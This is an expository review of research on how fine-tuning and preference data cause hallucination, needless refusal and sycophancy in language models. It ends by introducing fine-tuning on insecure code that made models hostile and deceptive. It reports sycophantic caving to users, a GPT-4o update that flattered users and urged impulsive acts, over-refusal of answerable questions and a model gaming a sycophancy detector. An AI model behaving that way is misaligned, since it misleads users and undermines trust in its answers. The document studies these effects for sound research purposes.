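Fine-tuning data also affects what a model writes when it has no basis for an answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model answers unfamiliar questions with a blind guess. If nothing it has already learned links a question to its target answer, it can still lower its loss during fine-tuning by learning which answers are common for unfamiliar questions.

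They tested this by training Llama 2 7B on two versions of a multiple-choice dataset, both with only correct answers as targets. In one, the correct options for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, they were always B or C, in equal numbers, while the familiar questions still used all four letters. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the second version came closer to splitting its answers evenly between B and C.

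The same happened with open questions. As questions became less familiar, a model trained on true answers to unfamiliar questions gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to answer the unfamiliar ones with "I don't know" gave that response more often. When Kang and colleagues attached the same number of "I don't know" targets to randomly chosen questions, the model refused familiar and unfamiliar questions at about the same rate. For a model to learn to refuse selectively, the refusals in its training data have to follow a pattern it can detect, namely its own lack of knowledge.

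### Newer models and the cause of the damage

Gekhman and colleagues used only one model, but the loss of known facts also occurs in newer ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and with Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on other highly known facts reached 93% within two passes and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained no unknown facts.

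Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places, some with names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers lowered it by at most 4. This suggests that the cause is not a general habit of guessing, which should make any new fact do similar harm. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a shortage of storage space is not a good explanation either.

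They propose that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way. Suppose the network represents each place by a vector $k$ and each possible answer $y$ by a vector $u_y$. One training step on a new fact with answer $a$ then changes the score of answer $y$ for an old place by roughly

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

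where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. If the new fact puts Bergadena in Greece, the first product raises the score of "Greece". The second measures how similar the two places are, and so how much of that increase reaches Milan. After enough such steps, "Greece" can overtake "Italy".

The results for names that mixed real and random pieces fit this account. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two kinds of mixed name, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. The drop was larger for names that were more similar to real cities before fine-tuning. This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. A model could learn to guess only for strings that look like identifiers, much as it can learn a separate rule for greetings in capitals. The experiment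 also measured only facts the model had known, whereas Kang and colleagues studied blind guesses on questions a model can't answer.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the details of 2,000 of them through continued pretraining (further training on ordinary text) and left out the rest. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. When the fine-tuning facts about one attribute were all new to the model, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even though the test covered only people included in the continued pretraining.

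The harm was easier to predict from whether the fine-tuning data included known facts about an attribute than from the overall share of new facts. Accuracy fell slowly as Dang and colleagues replaced known facts about an attribute with unknown ones, provided some known ones remained. When they removed all the known ones, a small number of unknown facts did severe damage. A large, mostly familiar dataset can therefore still be risky if its few questions about one attribute all have answers that are new to the model.

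In tests with reasoning tasks, training on unknown facts also lowered performance on other tasks, by 17% to 19% when the wording was similar and by 6% to 7% when it was different. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference. As accuracy fell, the model's attention to the person's name in the question also decreased. A penalty that kept its attention from changing reduced the errors, so the shift in attention is probably part of the cause.

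Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiments on larger models, including one with 32 billion parameters. None of these studies tested the largest current models or models that reason at length before answering.

### Prompts with missing links, images and data

A prompt can also lack something that any model would need to answer it. This mismatch is visible in the pair itself, and it was common enough in Alpaca to attract attention. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's 52,002 instructions and responses, which Stanford researchers released in 2023. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) lists invented content, empty responses and requests to generate images among the dataset's faults.

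In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) examined 300 Alpaca examples that volunteers had changed or removed when cleaning the dataset. One prompt asks for a summary of a New York Times article but supplies only its web address. The target gives the article a title and describes its contents, though the model that wrote it could not open the link. Another asks for the species of a bird but supplies only the words "Image of a bird", and the target names a subspecies of egret. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that a model should ask for the missing material instead of assuming it.

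They compared each example with a similar one from the cleaned data and agreed that 146 were faulty. Of these, 29 needed an image, web access or something else that a text-only model lacks, and 13 left out necessary information, such as the numbers to average. These two groups are 29% of the faulty examples, but their share of all of Alpaca must be much lower, because the volunteers had already singled out the sample. Whether the web example is a mismatch also depends on the model. An assistant that can open links could learn to read the article, if the target describes what the article says.

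Such targets teach a model to respond to a link as if it had read the page, much as the X-ray models learned to describe earlier scans they had never received.

Automatic detection worked only moderately well. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked examples by the average probability a small model gave the target's tokens during training, lowest first. They scored the rankings by average precision, which is higher when faulty examples are nearer the top. For prompts with missing information, the score was 72%, compared with 48% for a random order. For images and web links, it was 62%, compared with 51%. Generic summaries are easy to predict, which may be why their probability is a weak sign of a fault.

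Cleaning Alpaca made models better overall, although the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of missing inputs. Chen, Li and colleagues (*AlpaGasus*, 2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every response from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. Human judges then compared 13-billion-parameter models trained on the filtered and the full data. They preferred the filtered-data model's answers on 63 of 160 prompts and the full-data model's on 33, and judged the rest equal.

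On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the filtered model scored slightly lower, 46.1% against 47.9%. A model trained on a random selection of the same size scored 45.0%, so the drop probably comes from less data. Because the filter removed low-rated answers of every kind, the comparison can't show whether the model stopped answering as if it had read links.

### Removing new facts or learning them safely

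Stopping training early is the easiest remedy for unknown facts in the data, since the model learns most of them late. Gekhman and colleagues warn that this may work less well when the data covers many tasks, because each task can have a different best stopping point.

Dropping the unknown examples avoids this problem and did not lower accuracy in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. But sorting their full dataset required generating more than 15 million answers, and the sorting would have to be repeated for another model because it would have learned different facts. Long answers are even harder to sort, since one answer may mix known and unknown claims. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 nevertheless adopted the principle of matching fine-tuning examples to what the model learned in pretraining.

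Even careful selection doesn't prevent all forgetting. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B only on maybe-known facts. Afterwards, 21% and 14% of the highly known facts had dropped to a lower category, though chance variation between tests explains some of the drop. But 31% and 43% of the weakly known facts had moved up, even though the training data did not contain them. Li and colleagues used these newly accessible facts in a second round of training, along with some highly known ones to limit forgetting.

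Another option is to replace unfamiliar targets with the model's own answers. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), a study of assistants that answer product questions, found that training Llama 3 on its own answers reduced hallucination about as much as training it on answers from the more capable GPT-4o.

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to limit the damage without removing any data. In one, they trained only the attention layers, which combine information from different words. In the other, self-distillation, they trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then continued training on all the data, penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's.

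| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | over 93% | 91% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Both methods also worked on 15,000 Alpaca examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 85.2% and scored slightly higher on a test of general helpfulness. Training only the attention layers raised accuracy to 86.0% but lost some of the improvement in helpfulness. These methods protect what a model already knows, but the experiments did not test whether it admits ignorance about anything else.

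The order of the data matters too. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the data. It was almost as accurate as a model trained only on known facts, and more accurate than one trained on the same examples in shuffled order. Developers who use this method still need to find enough facts that the model knows.

If a model has to learn new facts, developers can teach them through continued pretraining before they fine-tune it to answer questions. Dang and colleagues' experiments somewhat support this approach, because fine-tuning did little harm when the facts were about people the model had already read about. The continued pretraining took a lot of work, with 50 rewordings of each biography to teach just four facts per person. Their main comparison also starts after this stage, so it doesn't show whether the stage damaged older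 knowledge. If interference causes the harm, it probably did some damage here too, since the new facts go into the same network.

Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model facts it has to use and not just repeat. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) found that a fine-tuned model did not reason reliably about specialist material it had just learned.

### Training models to say they do not know

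Unknown examples can also be useful if their targets are changed. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a method that finds the training questions beyond a model's knowledge and trains the model to decline to answer them. Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple version on a training set where half the questions were unknown, replacing the target of every unknown example with "I don't know". This table shows the results per 100 test questions, calculated from the accuracy and answer rates they report.

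| Target for unknown facts | Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, the new targets prevented about 35 wrong answers but also lost about 7 correct ones. That is a good trade when errors have serious consequences, as in medicine, but less so in a quiz. Extra training no longer made the answers less accurate, though the model refused slightly more often.

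*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) explains one source of needless refusals. A model may represent two questions almost identically even though it can answer only one of them. If it is trained to answer one and say "I don't know" to the other, it may learn to refuse both. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning also makes some previously unknown facts available, so the "I don't know" labels can go out of date and the model may still be learning to refuse questions it can now answer.

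It is also unclear how far trained refusal carries over to new situations. *R-Tuning* reports that refusal generalises across tasks. But in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model had apparently learned to follow the instruction instead of recognising such questions by itself.

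Refusal training can also interfere with other training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they could not answer. Teaching the models to refuse harmful requests first substantially reduced their general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model caution without a fixed refusal for each unknown question. According to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open source models*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers it one way to correct bad habits that models learn from imitation. The result depends on how answers and refusals are scored. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When declining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, since even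 a random choice among four options averages −1.75. When declining scored 0, it declined more and more often. A model that maximised this second reward would answer only if it were more than 60% sure, so it would decline even when its answer had an even chance of being right.

For long answers, Kang and colleagues used a reward model to score how factual each response was. Reward models have the same weakness as the models they train. If most unfamiliar responses in their training data have high scores, they learn to give high scores to claims they can't check. Kang and colleagues therefore trained theirs on responses from the same base model. These responses tended to be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, so they received low scores.

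With this reward model, 64% of the claims in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% for a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses and 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone. For film and book plots, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. Answers on obscure subjects also became vaguer. When asked about the series *Sam and Friends*, the model with only supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained with the cautious rewards wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets.

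## How training pairs teach sycophancy

A model that can answer a question correctly may still switch to a wrong answer when the user disagrees. Preference training can make this more common in two ways. Raters may prefer responses that agree with the user, so the labels reward agreement. Even when all the labels look reasonable, a model can become more sycophantic because of which models wrote the responses in the pairs.

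### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five chat assistants they tested. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human preferences contribute to this, they analysed 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful and how assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a model that predicts the rater's choice from these features:

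$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if response $A$ has more of feature $i$, $-1$ if $B$ has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. The model predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted whether a response won, though it was not always the most predictive. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. These are correlations in one dataset, and they depend on how GPT-4 assessed the responses.

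Sharma and colleagues also tested whether reward models and people prefer persuasive falsehoods to corrections. For each of 266 misconceptions, they had a model write 4,096 replies that agreed with it and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these sycophantic replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also became less reliable at choosing the correction as the misconceptions got harder.

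A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker preference for agreement. Much of it was justified, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. A language model graded how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

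| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap was often largest where the user was right. The exception in the table is Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own prompts. Its voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about moral or personal matters, while the annotators of Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly favoured disagreement. The preference for flattery therefore varied between groups of raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the labels, so their results don't show how much sycophancy each dataset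 would cause. They note that even justified agreement could teach a model to associate agreeing in general with reward.

AI judges can have the same bias if their instructions contain it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Under the rules for social harmony, the judge had to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with judges that followed such rules, and compared it with models trained with judges that favoured the opposite value.

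For each of the 20 values, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often than the model it was compared with, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. The effect is small, especially as the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the model trained to show the value agreed inappropriately more often for some values and less often for others.

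### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the condition for this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They start from the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model, which is the model before this stage. Each response's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

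$$\pi_\gamma(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\gamma r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

The number $\gamma$ is the strength of the optimisation, and $Z$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose the user holds a false belief and a share $p$ of the base model's responses agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\gamma r}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. After training, the share that agrees is

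$$\frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1-p)\, m_0}.$$

Sycophancy therefore increases exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. When the optimisation is weak, this happens if agreeing responses have the higher average reward.

For example, suppose 20% of the base model's responses agree with the false belief, and raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one 56% of the time, which is about as large as any effect Sharma and colleagues measured for a single feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward for agreeing responses is then higher by $\log\frac{0.56}{0.44} \approx 0.24$. With $\gamma = 1$, the share of responses that agree rises from 20% to 24%. With $\gamma = 4$ it reaches 40%, and with $\gamma = 10$ it reaches 74%, well above the raters' 56%.

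If the base model almost never agrees with the false belief, the same optimisation has little to amplify. With $\gamma = 10$, it raises an agreement rate of 0.1% to only about 1.1%.

Average rewards can mislead when the optimisation is strong. Suppose every agreeing response has a reward of 1, while 90% of the corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 10% are excellent and have a reward of 5. The agreeing responses average 1 and the corrections average 0.5, so weak optimisation with $\gamma = 0.1$ raises the share of agreeing responses slightly, from 20% to 20.6%. But with $\gamma = 1$, the few excellent corrections have the most influence, and the share falls to 4%. A few very persuasive sycophantic responses could instead raise the share.

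The rate at which raters prefer agreeing responses can also be misleading, because the average reward depends on the average log-odds, in which rare but lopsided comparisons count heavily. If an agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the comparisons but only 1% of the time in the rest, it wins 54% overall. But the average log-odds are slightly negative, so corrections get a slightly higher reward on average.

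Shapira and colleagues tested the condition with public reward models. For each question, they sampled 64 responses that agreed with a user's wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. They then generated several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more responses made the kept response more sycophantic on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

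This may explain why optimisation had mixed effects in Sharma and colleagues' experiments. Reinforcement learning made some kinds of sycophancy more common in Claude 2, but choosing the best of up to 32 responses from an earlier model made two kinds less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages must have contributed.

The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which no real system has. The researchers also instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting responses, so the 30% to 40% rate may not hold for responses that models give unprompted.

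### Feedback from the person who asked

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later because of this sycophancy.

OpenAI blamed its reward signals. In statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, adds that some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because it had done well in trials with users. Those trials probably had the same bias as the ratings, because both relied on what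 users liked at the time. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

Shapira and colleagues predict that models will become more sycophantic if the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses. A rater who shares the user's misconception tends to prefer the response that confirms it, and when users rate answers to their own questions, the rater always shares the user's misconceptions. They have not tested this prediction. The large gap for invalid moral or personal claims in Chatbot Arena is consistent with it, but the three datasets differ in many other ways.

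Working conditions might also bias raters. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to prefer emotionally validating responses. Suppose raters choose the validating response 50% of the time when rested and 62% of the time when strained, and half of all labels come from strained raters. The overall rate would then be 56%, and as with other shared biases, collecting more labels from the same people would not reveal the problem. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but does not measure the effect.

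### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

In all these cases, a careful reader could in principle find pairs in which the chosen response wrongly agrees with the user. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where looking for such pairs hardly helps. The paper studies OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions.

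The study measured sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model tested answered correctly at first. The user then challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, 32% after DPO and 33% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

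The DPO data contained about 260,000 pairs, and the developers made nearly half of them by delta learning. A strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the chosen responses, and a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The idea is that a student model can learn from the difference in quality between two teachers, even if neither is better than the student. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. The sycophancy rate was 38% after training only on the delta-learning pairs and 21% after training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

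Blank and colleagues found hardly any pairs that could have taught this behaviour directly. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations. In 11 of those, the user corrected a fact, and both responses complied. An AI judge found that chosen responses agreed with users no more often than rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time. By Shapira and colleagues' reasoning, such labels should reduce sycophancy.

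The difference between the teachers seems to be the cause. On the same test, Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B did so 0.6% of the time. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and trained 15 more students on responses from other pairs of teachers. The log-ratio $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy ($R^2 = 0.76$), where $s_C$ is the sycophancy rate of the teacher that wrote the chosen responses and $s_R$ is the rate of the other teacher. The table shows some of the results, with each teacher's own rate in brackets.

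| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
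| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

Reversing the labels on the original pairs, as in the last row, reduced sycophancy to 0.6%. However, the student's accuracy on the full set of questions also fell from 56% to 39%, partly because it often ran out of space before giving an answer. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the student still switched 82% of the time.

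The student in the top row became far more sycophantic than either of its teachers. This can happen because DPO rewards a contrast and doesn't simply imitate the chosen responses. If one teacher writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

$$\log\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two teachers give to a response. For Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the odds of switching to a wrong answer differ by a factor of about 26. A student that starts at 12.5% and applies this full factor to its own odds would end up at 79%, and one that applies only its square root would end up at 42%. Imitating Qwen3-32B perfectly would give only 13.6%.

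Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the whole dataset raised sycophancy to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other training methods that contrast good and bad responses all raised it at least as much as DPO did.

It is less certain that students pick up the teachers' sycophancy itself. Larger models in the study were often more sycophantic, so students might instead learn to behave like a larger model. The two OLMo-2 teachers help to separate these explanations, because the smaller one is more sycophantic. The student became more sycophantic when the smaller teacher wrote the chosen responses, as the log-ratio predicts. But Qwen3-4B is also slightly more sycophantic than Qwen3-14B, yet the student's sycophancy rate was only 6.6% when Qwen3-4B wrote the chosen responses, compared with 24.5% when Qwen3-14B did. The log-ratio is therefore a useful predictor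 but probably not the whole cause.

The finding also held for a second model, Tülu-3-8B. Its original DPO data, which a GPT judge had selected from many models' responses, lowered sycophancy from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

All the student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covered only one kind of sycophancy. The increase also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, OLMo-3-7B switched answers about 97% of the time both before and after DPO, so training had almost no room to raise that rate.

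### Why removing pairs did not help

Blank and colleagues tried to find the pairs responsible for sycophancy with probe-based data attribution, which compares how each pair changes a model's internal activations with how they change when the model shows the unwanted behaviour. The method had worked well for a different behaviour, but removing the 60,000 pairs it ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy.

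A signal can be too weak to see in one pair and still be strong in a whole dataset. Suppose every pair pushes the student slightly towards giving in, and 50 times as strongly in another direction that depends on the pair's topic and wording. Anyone who judges a single pair will see only the topic and wording. Over 125,000 pairs, the slight pushes add up to 125,000 times the size of one, while the others mostly cancel and grow only by a factor of about $\sqrt{125{,}000} \approx 354$. The shared push is then about seven times as strong as the rest. Random label errors cancel in the same way.

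If the shared push is about the same in every pair, a filter can't usefully rank the pairs by it. Its scores will mostly reflect topic and wording, so it will do little better than deleting pairs at random. In the example, deleting half the pairs leaves a shared push that is still five times as strong as the rest. If 1,000 openly sycophantic pairs had caused the behaviour instead, a filter that found and deleted them would have prevented it.

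Sycophancy rose with the amount of training data, which fits this explanation. The sycophancy rate was 14% after training on 10,000 random delta-learning pairs, 27% after 50,000 and 33% after 100,000. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official model. Still, the filtering test removed less than a quarter of the full dataset, so it doesn't prove that every filter would fail.

Blank and colleagues also tried the reverse, which was to pick out the pairs that should teach sycophancy best. They used logit-linear selection, a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026. It asks how much an instruction $s$, such as one to give in to pressure, would change a model's preference between the two responses:

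$$w = \big[\log p(y_c \mid x, s) - \log p(y_r \mid x, s)\big] - \big[\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)\big].$$

If the instruction makes the chosen response $e^{2}$ times as probable and the rejected one $e^{0.5}$ times as probable, then $w = 1.5$. Blank and colleagues divided $w$ by the length of the two responses and kept the pairs with the highest scores. Training on these pairs is meant to make a student act as if it had received the instruction, even though the instruction appears in none of them.

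Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring delta-learning pairs made students at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones. With the settings used for OLMo 3, there was no difference, and removing the 25,000 pairs from the dataset did not reduce sycophancy. Selecting pairs by the same method did increase sycophancy when Blank and colleagues applied it to Tülu 2.5, a more varied collection of preference data. Selection presumably works there because some pairs favour sycophancy more than others, whereas the delta-learning pairs all come from the same two teachers.

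### Subliminal learning

These results resemble subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In the original experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes favoured cats too, and could answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

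The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. That can't explain the main sycophancy results, because Blank and colleagues trained all of the student's parameters. They also controlled their data less strictly. They used ordinary prompts and responses and had not removed every trace of the trait, which the researchers who created the number sequences had tried to do.

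*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that classical subliminal learning does not carry over to a different student model, while the effects of logit-linear selection do. Sycophancy passed from Qwen and Llama teachers to an OLMo student. The paper introduces SALVE, a method that searches for an instruction that would explain a whole dataset. On preference data selected for sycophancy or malicious behaviour, it recovered instructions that reflected the hidden trait. Such a tool could be better at detecting thinly spread signals than one that judges each pair separately, but the test used data that researchers had deliberately selected for the trait.

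### Remedies

Arithmetic data in which the user is always right can teach a model to agree. One remedy is to add synthetic examples in which the user is wrong and the target politely disagrees. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy. The added examples also need to include users who are right, because data in which the user is always wrong could teach the model to contradict people.

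Training against sycophancy could also make a model less responsive to good arguments. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that giving in to a user is closely related to the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. In its experiments, models sided more often with an apparently reliable source than with a user who contradicted it. Developers should therefore also check that the model still revises its answers when the user supplies real evidence.

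To limit sycophancy that comes from the teachers, Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates, for instance by having a judge select from a large pool. The GPT-judged data produced less sycophancy than the delta-learning data, but still raised it from 12% to 21%. Even with similar rates, sycophancy can rise. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B differ by less than two percentage points, yet the student trained on their responses had a sycophancy rate of 24.5%. It may be safer to take the chosen responses from a model that is both stronger and less sycophantic than the source of the rejected ones. With OLMo-2-32B for the chosen responses and OLMo-2-7B for the rejected ones, sycophancy stayed at about 12% and accuracy rose slightly. Such a pair may be hard to find, and developers would also need to compare the two models on every other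 trait they care about.

Where raters favour agreement, developers can correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from any response that agrees with a user's false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

In the example with raters who choose agreement 56% of the time, the penalty is 0.24, equal to the advantage that the agreeing responses had. Training with this penalty keeps the share of agreeing responses at 20%. This is provably the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from increasing, but it doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was before training.

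They have not tested the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. A model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by implying agreement with a false belief by leaving information out.

A simpler correction is to add a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input. When Sharma and colleagues inserted one before each conversation, the Claude 2 reward model selected less sycophantic responses, though it still did much worse than a perfect judge of truth would have.

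Neither correction naturally fits the OLMo data. DPO has no separate reward model to adjust, and the data's labels mostly favoured the truth already. Noise-robust DPO would not help either, because it corrects for wrong labels.

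## How the prompt changes what a wrong answer teaches

Code with a security hole is a bad answer for someone who wants to run it, but a teacher might ask for it as an example. When researchers fine-tuned models on such code and the prompts hadn't asked for the security hole, the models became hostile and deceptive on unrelated topics. The same code had little of this effect when the prompts asked for it. What a model learns from a target therefore depends partly on whether the prompt explains it, so developers who can't remove bad targets can limit the harm by changing the prompts to explain them.

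### Insecure code with and without a request

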